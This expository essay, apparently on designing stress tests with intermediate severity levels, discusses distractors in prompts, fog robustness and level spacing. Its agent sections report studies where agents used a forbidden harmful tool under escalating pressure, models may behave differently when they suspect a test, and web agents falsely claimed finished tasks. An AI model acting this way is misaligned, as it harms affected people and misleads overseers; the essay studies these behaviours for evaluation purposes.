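Language models tend to use information at the start and end of a long text and neglect what lies between, a pattern that Liu and colleagues named "lost in the middle" in 2024. *NanoKnow* (2026) found it again in a small model, nanochat, which did worst when the passage with the answer stood between distractors. A test that placed the passage only at the start and the end would miss this failure. Position is an ordered variable, but it isn't a degree of disturbance, since a passage in the middle is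 no more damaged than one at the end. *NanoKnow* also increased the number of distractors from one to four, and accuracy in one setting fell from 44.7% to 37.8%.

### Partly relevant distractors

Suppose a model has to find the year the Forth Bridge opened. A passage about bananas should do little harm. A passage about when the Tay Bridge, also in Scotland, opened might mislead the model, while one about when the Forth Bridge opened would give it the answer. If a test uses passages ranging from the least to the most relevant, harm is almost bound to peak in between, because the most relevant passage contains the answer. A narrower hypothesis worth testing is that, among passages that don't contain the answer, related ones do more harm than unrelated ones.

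Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) ran the most direct test in *The First Drop of Ink*. They hid one passage containing the answer among many that didn't, then replaced unrelated passages with related ones while keeping the total length the same. A second language model had removed any related passage that gave the answer away. The unrelated text was a repeated filler sentence in one version and random Wikipedia passages in the other. Related passages generally lowered accuracy in both versions, on four sets of questions.

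*The Distracting Effect* (2025) also supports the hypothesis, but less directly. The researchers scored each passage that lacked the answer by the probability that a model would try to answer from it instead of declining. When placed beside the correct passage, those scoring above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and those scoring below 0.2 lowered it much less. These scores measure how a model reacts to a passage, so they can't show that relevance caused the drop in accuracy. The comparison also tests only the endpoints, because it omits every passage that scored between 0.2 and 0.8.

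When Gupta and colleagues made distractors more like the target problem, accuracy fell in the arithmetic stories and especially in the analogies, but not in the chains. The chain questions named the items they were about, which was enough to identify the right chain.

A related distractor can even help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top answers were "love" and "football". When they put a statement that Russian is the main language of Russia before the sentence, the top answers included "Spanish". The distractor also made "Russian" more likely, but it made clear what kind of answer the sentence needed.

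The hypothesis therefore holds as a tendency, and the exceptions probably depend on what the related passage contains. A related passage does harm when it offers a rival answer or rule that the question doesn't exclude, but it can help when it clarifies an ambiguous question. A tester who grades passages only by topic will mix harmful passages with helpful ones.

### The first tenth of misleading passages

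Gao and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the share of related distractors. A language model weighs the parts of its input by *attention*, a set of weights that add up to 1. If a share p of the distractors is related to the question, the weight on the passage with the answer is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

Here a is the distractors' combined weight if all are unrelated, b is their combined weight if all are related, and c is the weight of the remaining text, each relative to the weight of the passage with the answer.

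Weights grow exponentially with a score for how well each passage matches the question. In an illustration with 100 distractors, Gao and colleagues give the right passage a score of 9, related ones 8 and unrelated ones 1. Then a = 100 × e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.03 and b = 100 × e⁻¹ ≈ 37. With c set to zero:

| Share of related distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the right passage | 97% | 71% | 21% | 5% | 3% |

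The curve falls at every step, so its lowest point is not in the middle. A tester who drew a straight line between the ends would expect 87% at a share of 10%, but the formula gives 21%. The straight-line rule for mixtures doesn't apply because the distractors compete inside a single prompt.

Measured accuracy followed the same general shape. With 128,000 tokens of context, the three models plotted in the paper lost accuracy steeply over the first 10% of the range and only slightly after that. Gao and colleagues divided the loss over the first 10% by the loss over the whole range. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one set of questions with filler text, the ratio was 0.58, compared with 0.1 for a straight-line decline.

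This ratio would also reveal an interior peak. When accuracy is lower at 100% than at 0%, a ratio above 1 means a few related distractors do more harm than a full set. But each accuracy comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. The ratio was negative in some settings, meaning the first 10% caused no loss.

The ratio doesn't describe the mildest cases either. Each passage had 100 to 150 tokens, so the longest prompts held roughly 1,000 passages, and a tenth of those is about 100 related distractors. A search tool that returns ten misleading pages adds far fewer.

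The shape of the curve matters more to a developer than the worst case. In the illustration, removing half of a full set of related distractors raises attention on the right passage from 3% to only 5%. In filtering experiments, Gao and colleagues found that most of the gain came from shortening the text, and that removing related distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained.

### Agents under pressure to break a rule

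An *agent* is a language model that can act, for example by calling software tools. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents at 13 levels of pressure. Each agent had a task, a safe tool for doing it, and a forbidden tool that would also complete it. The instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. Both tools were simulated, and the safe one always returned an error that the agent couldn't fix.

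At level 0, the agent received only the task. Twelve messages then raised the pressure, each from a sender at least as senior as the last. Sehwag and colleagues defined numbered steps for each of six kinds of pressure, including time, money and threats to replace the agent. Deadlines, for example, ranged from more than six months away to less than an hour away. Across 979 scenarios, the average model used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of runs at level 0 and in 46.9% by the end of level 12.

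These percentages can't fall as pressure rises, because each run goes through the levels in order and stops at the first violation. A run that ends at level 2 still counts as a violation at level 12. The violation rate at a single level is the number of new violations divided by the number of runs still going. The table gives this rate for two models as approximate percentages, calculated from the published totals and the share of violations at each level.

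| Pressure level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: violations so far | 4 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 46 |
| GPT-4o: new violations among remaining runs | 4 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: violations so far | 4 | 31 | 51 | 64 | 71 | 76 | 77 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: new violations among remaining runs | 4 | 28 | 29 | 26 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

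For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate of new violations peaks at level 2 and almost vanishes by level 12. Only runs in which the model has already held out eleven times reach level 12, so this decline doesn't show that mild pressure is more dangerous than extreme pressure. Suppose the model never breaks the rule in 22% of scenarios, breaks it at once in 4%, and in the rest has a 43% chance of breaking it after each message, whatever the message says. The rate among remaining runs would then fall from 33% at level 1 to 7% at level 6 and 3% at level 8, much like the observed rate. The data are therefore compatible with later messages being no more effective than the first.

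By the later levels, the agent has also seen more failed attempts with the safe tool, because the whole history stays in its context. It might turn to the forbidden tool after the tenth error even if every message were neutral. Starting a fresh run at each level would separate the effect of the pressure's strength from the effects of its duration and of only the more resistant cases reaching later levels.

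Sehwag and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless-sounding names for the forbidden tools but kept the warnings. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the new names raised total violations by 2 percentage points at level 0, 8 or 9 points by levels 1 and 2, and only 1 point by level 12. The model broke the rule sooner but hardly more often in the end, so a test of only the lowest and highest levels would miss most of the effect. The peak depends on measuring in percentage points, because the gap in log-odds shrinks steadily from about 0.5 at level 0 to 0.05 at level 12. The early rise in violations still matters to anyone whose agents face only mild pressure.

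### Extreme scenarios that look like tests

A model might behave better in an extreme scenario than in a moderate one because the extreme one looks like a test. For example, an agent might agree to hide a small accounting error but refuse to hide one that will bankrupt a country within the hour, because it concludes that people would not leave a real decision of that size to a chatbot. Violations would then peak at moderate stakes.

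No known study varies how extreme a scenario is while keeping the rest the same, so this hypothesis is untested. The falling rate of new violations in Gemini 2.0 Flash fits the hypothesis, but selection explains it equally well, because the cases that have not yet produced a violation are the more resistant ones. *PropensityBench* calls one of its six kinds of pressure "evaluation awareness", but this pressure varies how closely people will check the agent's actions, not how extreme the scenario is.

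The first half of the hypothesis has some support. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks, which companies probably don't use these models for yet. A model with this information could reasonably treat the task itself as evidence of a test, however realistic the details are.

The second half is less certain because a model's suspicion about its situation can make it misbehave more or less. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a model made by Anthropic, distinguishes between believing it is in a simulation, which may increase misbehaviour because its actions seem to have no consequences, and realising that someone is testing its conduct, which may reduce misbehaviour. An extreme scenario could prompt both thoughts.

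Recognition is also seldom a clear yes or no. In more than half of their runs, most models in that investigation considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. In many transcripts, the model said at some points that a service was real and at others that it wasn't. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that it was real.

Most developers of such tests try to avoid extreme scenarios, so comparisons between intermediate and extreme pressure are harder to find in existing data. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) covers 24 models and uses machine-written scenarios that reviewers screened for realism. A separate group of people then rated the scenarios' realism at an average of 4.10 out of 5. Such screening is sensible for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it removes the upper end of the pressure range. Human ratings also don't measure whether a model would detect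 that a scenario is artificial.

A direct test would need to separate the effect of greater harm from the effect of suspicion that the scenario is a test. Raising the stakes usually increases the harm that a violation would do, and a model may refuse for that reason alone. The tester would have to vary how far-fetched the story is while holding the harm constant, and record how often the model's reasoning mentions a test at each level of implausibility.

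### Groups with a rising share of instructed agents

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and gave alignment instructions, which tell an agent to behave ethically, to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the agents in each group. As that share rose, scores on an index of harmful collective behaviour trended down in English and up in Japanese.

Fukui reports effects of −1.84 in English and +0.77 in Japanese, measured as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. If the trends are steady, testing only the endpoints in both languages would have revealed the reversal, while testing in English alone would have missed it no matter how many levels were used.

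But the experiment is too small to exclude a bump at intermediate shares. If its 150 simulations were divided evenly, each combination of language and share had 15. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.37 standard deviations, so a bump of 0.7 standard deviations at the 50% share could easily go undetected. A bump that size would be almost as large as the whole Japanese effect, which is only moderately well supported (p = 0.038). Fukui later tested three families of models and found the English benefit in all of them, but the Japanese harm only in some.

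### An inverted U within the margin of error

In *External Hippocampus*, Yan (2025) tested a system that sometimes raised a small language model's *temperature*, making its choice of words more random, when the model appeared to be stuck on a problem. Yan varied how readily the system did this and explicitly concluded that an intermediate setting worked best. Phi-3-mini solved 65.8, 68.0 and 65.6% of 500 problems at the low, middle and high settings.

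The middle setting beat the other two by 2.2 and 2.4 points, or 11 and 12 of the 500 problems. An accuracy of 68% on 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 500), or 2.1 points, so each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points if the three results came from separate sets of problems. Because the problems were the same, the error may be smaller, as with the glass blur results. But the 2.2-point lead would still be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 6% of the answers changed from right to wrong, or wrong to right, between the two settings.

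The shape adds little evidence, because the middle of three results would be the highest one time in three if the setting made no difference. Yan found a similar curve for a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, which scored 65.4, 66.6, 66.0 and 65.6% at four settings. Chance would produce both curves, with the peak at the same setting, about once in 24 attempts. That makes the pattern somewhat more credible, but the second peak is only six problems above that model's lowest score.

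A larger problem is that the curve omits the result without intervention. Phi-3-mini also solved 68.0% of problems without any intervention, so the full sequence is 68.0, 65.8, 68.0 and 65.6%. This isn't an inverted U, and the best setting did no better than no intervention. Qwen-2.5-3B solved 64.4% without intervention, so its curve keeps its shape. A tester would need about 7,000 problems per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.2 points, if each setting used different problems.

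This experiment also varies the strength of a remedy, not the stress on the model, so a remedy working best at moderate strength doesn't imply that moderate stress does the most harm.

### StressWeb and kinds of disturbance without levels

Some benchmarks disturb an agent in many ways but only at one strength. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten artificial websites with 149 tasks, such as filling in forms. The websites had a stable version and six disturbed ones. Four of the disturbed versions altered the layout, cluttered the page's code, made actions fail at random with a probability of 0.35, or added pop-ups. The other two required a double click on some buttons, one with a notice and one without. The table shows the percentage of checkpoints that the agents passed.

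| | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.9 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Cluttered code | 49.8 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Altered layout | 45.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Failed actions | 46.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Double click, with notice | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Double click, no notice | 26.2 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that agents cope fairly well with visual noise, less well with unreliable actions and worst with changed rules. The large drop for double clicks is probably real, since people completed every task in all seven versions. But the order of the milder disturbances depends on how strong each one was made. Failed actions might have done less harm than cluttered code if the failure probability had been 0.1 instead of 0.35.

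The results also don't show where the ranking of models changes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost equal on stable sites, but GPT-5.2 leads by 7.5 points when the layout is altered. It might lead by more under slight changes to the layout, or fall behind under heavy ones.

Testing at a single level also can't reveal a peak in undetected errors. Agents often declared a task complete when it wasn't, and under changed rules their claims of completion outnumbered real successes by up to 5.3 to 1. False claims might be most common when actions fail only occasionally, because an agent that has just seen a button work has little reason to check it. If the button never worked, the agent would have more chances to notice. Bai and colleagues made the failure rate adjustable, so they could test this without building anything new.

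They would have to account for the step limit, however. People needed 7.0 steps on stable sites and 10.3 when actions failed, close to the 10.8 expected if they simply repeated each failed action. The agents averaged 49 to 80 steps on stable sites, with a limit of 100. An agent that needs 60 steps on a stable site would need about 92 at a failure probability of 0.35 and 120 at 0.5. At 0.5, it would run out of steps even if it noticed and repeated every failed action, so the test would mostly measure the effect of the limit.

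## Choosing the stress variable and its levels

Suppose a harbour authority is buying a camera system that identifies approaching boats. The system works in clear air, and everyone expects it to fail in very thick fog. To find out what happens in between, the testers have to choose a measure of fog, check that boats get harder to identify as that measure rises, and decide how thin and how thick the fog should get. Then they place levels in that range and use the first results to decide where to add more.

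### Metres, quality ratings and distances between data sets

A physical quantity is usually the best choice, because the harbour can look it up in its weather records. For fog, that quantity is visibility. At a distance of z metres, an object keeps a share t = exp(−βz) of its contrast, where β is the density of the fog. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) defines visibility V as the distance at which 2% of the contrast is left, which gives V = 3.912/β. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses 5%, which gives V of about 3/β. The same fog can therefore have a visibility of 65 m in one study and 50 m in another, so a tester should always state the threshold.

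Verbal labels are much harder to compare across studies. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, has light, moderate and dense fog with visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 m. The three levels in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) are 75, 50 and 30 m, so the densest fog in *FogDrive* is about the middle level there.

Visibility measures how thick the fog is, but how much an image degrades also depends on the distance to the object. At a visibility of 50 m by the 5% definition, a boat 10 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 40 m away keeps 9%. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a set of laser-scanner recordings made with a fog machine, instead measures the signal that returns from the object. A recording is easy if at least 70% of the signal survives the fog, moderate from 40% to 70%, and hard below 40%. This scale orders the recordings better than visibility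 does, but weather stations don't report it.

Some stress variables look physical but aren't. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested a drone detector at ten values of fog density, β, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. Instead of measured distances, they used a formula based on how far each pixel is from the centre of the picture. They found almost no relation between the formula's values and the apparent size of the drones, and they describe their fog as a reproducible way to degrade pictures. Their densities therefore can't be converted into metres of visibility.

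A perceptual scale measures how much of the visible information a disturbance destroys. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula called Visual Information Fidelity to score each damaged picture from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (no visible information left). This helps when the same setting has opposite effects on different pictures, as when brightening hides objects in a bright picture but reveals them in a dark one.

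The scale also makes corruptions comparable. Shen and colleagues found that the five ImageNet-C severities cover 33% to 59% of the scale, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures below 0.5, and one network outscored another on these pictures but scored lower once the test included milder noise. However, the formula doesn't suit geometric changes such as rotation, and different kinds of noise affected people's accuracy about equally but networks' accuracy unequally.

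Sometimes there is no single quantity to vary, as when a system moves from one hospital to another. A tester can then calculate a distance between the two sets of data, such as the least total change that would turn one into the other. Such a distance can rank any collection of data sets, but the ranking depends on how the tester weights each kind of change. The distance also doesn't show how the data sets differ. Two hospitals can be equally far from the training data, one because its scans are slightly darker and the other because its patients are older, and only one of these differences may affect the model's performance.

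### Checking that higher levels are harder

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) show in *INCONVENIENT* how a sensible-looking severity setting can fail to control difficulty. Their benchmark tests models that make predictions from tables, such as the price of a house from its size and age. They pick training cases that misrepresent a relationship, for instance by exaggerating the effect of size on price, and test the trained model on ordinary cases. They made about 15,500 of these biased samples from 200 data sets.

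They controlled severity in three ways, including the minimum sample size, set as a share of the available cases, and the importance of the distorted feature. Smaller samples did more harm with every method they tested. Distorting the most important features lowered R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, by 0.18 to 0.29, while distorting the least important ones lowered it by less than 0.07.

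The third setting was the strength of the distortion, a factor of 1.15 to 5 for exaggerated relationships and 0.2 to 0.9 for weakened ones. It was the only setting that didn't work reliably as a dose, even though it looks most like one. In classification, exaggerating a relationship more strongly had no consistent effect on accuracy. In regression, where the model predicts a number, weakening a relationship slightly sometimes did more harm than weakening it a lot.

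Rezaeimanesh and colleagues think the cause is that distorting one relationship also changes others. Untargeted coefficients typically moved by 26 to 61% of their original size in regression and by more than 100% in classification. A stronger distortion of house size may therefore come with a weaker distortion of age.

Their selection method suggests another reason. The program starts with the cases that distort the relationship most and stops once the distortion reaches the requested factor. If the first batch triples the effect of size, requests for factors of 1.5 and 2 both return that batch. The requested factor is only a minimum, so a tester should plot the results against the distortion actually achieved.

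Their criterion for judging settings is poorly suited to finding intermediate failures. A setting passed if the models' losses changed monotonically with it, which is reasonable for a benchmark that needs adjustable difficulty. But this criterion would reject a variable on which models fail worst at intermediate levels. The benchmark also drops samples in which a stronger distortion does no more damage than a weaker one. If three rising levels caused losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the benchmark would drop the last and the rest would look monotone.

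Evidence that a scale orders difficulty should therefore come from a source other than the models under test, possibly from people. Shen and colleagues showed 7,718 participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. The harbour could ask its pilots to identify boats at every fog level. If the pilots do steadily worse as the fog thickens while the system does worst at intermediate levels, the system is probably responsible for the peak. The testers should look at the pilots' raw scores. For both people and networks, Shen and colleagues fitted curves that can only fall, which would hide any reversal.

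Another option is to calculate how well an ideal solver would do at each level. Suppose a sensor reads 0 for one kind of signal and 1 for another, the two kinds are equally common, and random noise is added to the readings. The best rule is to split the readings at 0.5. It gets 2% wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, 16% at 0.5 and 31% at 1. An ideal solver's error can never fall as noise is added, because a solver with the cleaner reading could add the extra noise itself and then use the best rule for the noisier reading. The same argument applies to any disturbance in which each level is produced by further damaging the one before. If a real system's error falls from one such level to the next, the task can't have become easier in principle.

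The third possibility is to measure the information left in the input, as the brightness checks on the disaster photographs did. Such measures need checking too. When Fauzan and Surya converted ImageNet-C's fog severities into metres, they first compared the spread of brightness in the foggy and clear pictures. By this measure, severity 5 was clearer than severity 1, because the artificial haze adds variation of its own. They then measured how much of the original contrast remained, which gave typical visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m. These typical values fall at every step, but visibility did so in only 52% of individual pictures.

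### How thin and how thick the fog should be

Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km, so the harbour's records might contain anything from 1 km down to a few metres. The tested range should include the conditions in which the system will be used and worse ones, up to the point where nobody could answer from the picture.

A stress range copied from a benchmark can miss the failure. Fauzan and Surya asked five small vision-language models to name the object in a red box from four options. They simulated fog at eight visibilities, halving from 250 m down to 1.95 m. Qwen3-VL-2B got 99% right on clear pictures, 97% at 62.5 m, 74% at 15.6 m, 38% at 7.8 m and 25%, chance level, at 3.9 m. ImageNet-C's most severe fog, severity 5, corresponds to a visibility of 55 m. No model's accuracy moved more than 5 points from its clean value at any ImageNet-C severity, so a team that stopped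 at severity 5 would conclude that these models cope with fog.

The collapse at 8 to 16 m may be partly due to the pictures rather than the models, because the typical scene was about 14 m deep and many of the objects had nearly vanished at those levels. The models did no better at 1.95 m than on a blank picture, but that shows only that they got nothing from the picture, not whether it contained anything usable. Testing people on the same pictures would help locate the limit of what can be recognized, as it did for the damaged photographs in *SnapBench*.

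Removing unanswerable pictures can also remove difficult ones that are still answerable. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog or a cartoon style to pictures in any amount. The generator sometimes destroyed the object, so they built a filter to remove those pictures and checked it against human labels. An older type of filter removed 90% of the ruined pictures but also 36% of the good ones, many of which were just difficult. Their filter removed 88% of the ruined pictures and 12% of the good ones. Discarding difficult pictures makes a classifier look more robust and could flatten a real peak in failures at intermediate stress levels.

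The right range also depends on the system. Levy Birkental and colleagues compared a detector trained on clear pictures with one trained on a mixture of clear and foggy ones. The table shows their mAP scores, multiplied by 100, at six of the eleven conditions.

| Fog density β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear pictures | 56.7 | 37.3 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
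| Trained on both | 51.5 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 9.3 |
| Difference | −5.2 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 32.0 | 26.7 | 7.1 |

The range starts too late for the first detector, which has already lost 19 points at the lightest fog, so how its score fell before that is unknown. It also ends too early for the second detector, which is still losing 7 points per step at the top of the range. Levy Birkental and colleagues note that an earlier detector, WARLearn, kept a stable score on everyday photographs over the same ten densities.

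The range of levels needed also depends on the outcome being measured. Fauzan and Surya extended their range to 1.95 m to see the models' confidence fall as well as their accuracy. For four of the five models, the confidence calculated from the answer probabilities still hadn't fallen halfway to the level of guessing.

### Three, five or seven levels

Suppose the harbour's system switches from camera to radar when visibility drops below 14 m. The camera is less reliable below 20 m, so the system misidentifies 40% of boats between 14 and 20 m and 5% at every other visibility. The table shows what five test designs would detect.

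| Number of levels | Spacing | Visibility in metres | Highest error rate found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal factors | 256, 32, 4 | 5% |
| 5 | Equal factors | 256, 91, 32, 11, 4 | 5% |
| 7 | Equal factors | 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 | 40% |
| 7 | Equal steps in visibility | 256, 214, 172, 130, 88, 46, 4 | 5% |
| 7 | Equal steps in density | 256, 22, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4 | 5% |

With seven levels spaced by equal factors, the testers find the peak, but only by luck. If a peak of the same width, measured as a ratio, were equally likely to be anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, they would find it about 9% of the time with three levels, 28% with five and 47% with seven. To be certain of finding it, they would need each level to be no more than 20 / 14 = 1.43 times the one below it, which takes 13 levels.

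Equal steps put most of the levels at one end of the range, and which end depends on whether the tester measures visibility or density. Equal factors, which are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, give the same levels for either measure, but they can't include zero, so the tester has to add the clear condition separately. Linear steps make sense when the tester expects failures in a known, narrow range, or when the variable has no natural ratio, as with the angle of a tilted page.

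Uneven gaps between levels also make a curve easy to misread. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe the step from clear air to a density of 0.05 as the steepest drop. That step has the largest total drop, 19.4 points, but it covers five times as much density as each later step. Its drop averages 3.9 points per 0.01 of density, compared with 9.5 for the next step.

Toxicologists have rules of thumb for this choice. *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors* counts a reversal only if the study had at least three doses and an untreated group. *EthoCRED*, a guide to studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, recommends at least three to five concentrations, usually a factor of 3.2 apart and never more than 10, chosen after a preliminary test to find the range. These rules work well for S-shaped curves, but at a factor of 3.2 the harbour's peak could easily fall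 between two levels.

A few levels are enough when the pattern is broad. In the drone experiment, training on foggy pictures gave a 32-point advantage at a density of 0.09, compared with −5 points at one end of the range and 7 at the other, so a single test at 0.09 would have revealed it. A few levels are also enough when the curve is monotone and the aim is only to detect whether there is an effect. In simulated drug experiments with three doses and an untreated group, *MSstatsResponse* found most of the strong effects by assuming a monotone response, and it recommends favouring low and high doses for that purpose. A harbour that followed this advice would be back to testing the endpoints and could miss a failure between them.

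Testers can also avoid gaps by drawing a severity at random for each picture instead of using fixed levels. Drenkow and Unberath do this, as do Shen and colleagues. If the harbour drew severities for 1,000 pictures evenly on a logarithmic scale from 256 to 4 m, about 85 pictures would fall between 14 and 20 m. The system would get about 34 of them wrong instead of the usual 4. Testers would easily notice the increase if they counted errors in narrow bands and didn't fit a curve that can only rise.

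### A rule of seven strengths for interpretability experiments

Researchers who study networks' inner workings often strengthen or weaken an internal signal to see what it does. *Criterion E2*, a proposed standard for such experiments, requires testing at least seven strengths. The result passes if the effect grows monotonically, with a threshold below which little happens and a plateau above which it stops growing. Researchers must also report the effect on other tasks at every strength.

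Requiring the whole curve is clearly better than testing one or two strengths, but seven strengths may still be too few. If they are evenly spaced over the suggested range of 0 to 20, they are 3.3 apart and would miss an effect that appears only at strengths between 1 and 3.

The monotone condition is harder to defend. A signal may have a real effect that fades or reverses when the signal becomes too strong, and this rule would count that as a failed experiment. The rule can also admit general damage to a network, which it is meant to exclude because such damage supposedly keeps making everything worse without a meaningful plateau. Fog is a very general form of damage, but Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy in fog barely changed down to 62.5 m, then dropped, then stayed at the level of guessing, so the curve has both a threshold and a plateau. The comparison with other tasks is better evidence that an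 effect is specific. A fairer rule would keep that comparison and the seven strengths, and treat a reversal as a result to repeat with more strengths around it.

### Adding levels after a first pass

Once a program produces the disturbance, adding levels takes mostly computing time. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026) demonstrates this with NRTK, a software package that applies realistic damage to pictures. The example notebook runs a detector for aerial photographs through a series of settings and uses a second package, MAITE, for the evaluation. Dünkel and colleagues published pictures at five levels, along with the sliders that produce any level in between.

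A sensible plan is to start with a coarse pass and then add levels where the curve bends. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the added levels would fall between 31 and 4 m, because results change little outside that range. But a bend appears only if a failure has already affected a tested level. In the harbour example, the five-level test gives 5% at every level, so the curve has no bend. The testers should therefore spend part of the second pass on the widest gaps between levels, and part on both sides of any point where the system changes its behaviour. They could have found one such point, the switch to radar at 14 m, in the manual.

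Testing the intermediate levels only if the system fails at the severe level is even riskier. According to *Chemical Effects on Breast Development, Function, and Cancer Risk*, some toxicity studies require examining tissue from the low- and middle-dose animals only if the high dose caused damage. The review recommends examining every group, because some chemicals act differently at low doses. The harbour's system has a 5% error rate at 4 m, so under that rule nobody would test it at 16 m.

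In *staircase methods*, each stress level depends on the previous result. In the version described in *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020), engineers test one item at a time, lowering the stress by a fixed step after a failure and raising it after a survival. The tests soon cluster around the stress at which half the items fail. The method needs a starting point close to that stress and a suitable step size. It also relies on each item having a fixed strength, so that an item that breaks at one load would break at any higher load.

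A classifier needn't behave like that. Suppose its error rates at eight levels are 2, 5, 45, 5, 5, 30, 70 and 95%. A staircase that starts at level 6 will move mostly between levels 5, 6 and 7. Each time it reaches level 5, it has less than a 0.3% chance of getting down to level 3 before it returns to level 6. The tester would report a threshold between levels 6 and 7 and miss the 45% error rate at level 3. A staircase that starts at level 1 would pass through level 3, but usually after only one or two tests there, and a failure or two would look like chance.

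Assuming a monotone curve is reasonable when there is a good argument for it. *Accelerating Psychometric Screening Tests With Bayesian Active Differential Selection* (2020) builds this assumption into a hearing test, since a louder tone is normally easier to hear, and the test needs fewer tones as a result. Other adaptive methods assume less. *NEST* (2024) describes some that use a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes mainly that nearby levels give similar results, and proposes a neural network for the same purpose. These methods estimate the whole curve and choose the next level where a test should be most informative. They can fit a curve that rises and then falls, but they can still miss a narrow peak if the model assumes the curve is very smooth.

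Medical researchers have faced the same choice when deciding which doses to test. For a trial of dexamethasone against heavy menstrual bleeding, clinicians couldn't be sure that a higher dose would always work better. *Development of a Bayesian response-adaptive trial design* therefore describes a trial that allows up to six doses, rather than simply comparing the highest dose with a placebo, and changes each dose's share of new patients as results come in.

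### Searching for the smallest shift that causes a failure

A tester can also choose an unacceptable result first, then look for the mildest condition that produces it. Fauzan and Surya use an accuracy threshold for this. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the threshold is 62%, halfway between 99% and the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 74% at 15.6 m and 38% at 7.8 m, so it crossed 62% at 12.4 m, a third of the way between those distances on a logarithmic scale.

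They scan from clear to murky and take the first level at which the error rate crosses the limit. This order matters if the error rate might fall again at murkier levels. A common shortcut is to test the middle of the range, discard the half that seems safe, and repeat. In the harbour example, with a limit of 20% errors, a tester using this shortcut would find acceptable results at 256, 32 and 4 m and conclude that no fog in the range causes a problem.

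The search can also run separately for each picture. Dünkel and colleagues call the smallest setting at which a classifier gets a picture wrong its *failure point*. The failure points were spread over the range for snow, but most were near a setting of 1.5 for the cartoon style. They say this may be because the classifiers started to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class.

A failure point shows the level at which a model first fails on a picture, but not whether it recovers at higher levels. The share of pictures that have failed by a given level can only rise, like the running totals of violations in *PropensityBench*, so a plot of it can't show a peak at intermediate levels. A tester who keeps the answer at every level can plot both this share and the share of pictures that fail at each level.

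True robust accuracy never recovers as the attack budget grows, so *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input. One search per input then gives the whole robustness curve, because the model withstands only budgets smaller than that change.

Other searches balance several aims. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) tests the part of a robot that finds screws in used laptops. Its method, PROBE, looks for disturbances that lower the detector's confidence and shift the position it reports while changing the picture as little as possible. It returns a set of disturbances that are the best compromises between these aims.

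Blanchet and colleagues apply the idea to a whole data set. If P is the original data and r is the highest acceptable average loss, they look for

the smallest distance between Q and P, such that the average loss on Q is at least r,

where Q can be any altered version of the data. The search may change the cases themselves or how much weight each one gets, and the tester sets a price for each. Making changes to the cases infinitely expensive leaves only changes in weight, and the reverse leaves only corruption. For the harbour, the cheapest route to 20% errors might turn out to be more small boats in the mix, which a test of fog alone would never reveal.

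The result depends on those weights, and the search may find a combination that no weather or traffic would produce. It also can't replace a graded test, because a larger r never needs a smaller shift, so this curve will be monotone however the system behaves in real fog.

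## Combining stressors and analysing the results

Suppose the harbour authority could save money by running a compressed version of its camera system. It tests both versions in thin, medium and thick fog and measures the percentage of boats that each one identifies correctly:

| | Thin fog | Medium fog | Thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 80 | 30 |
| Compressed | 93 | 50 | 28 |
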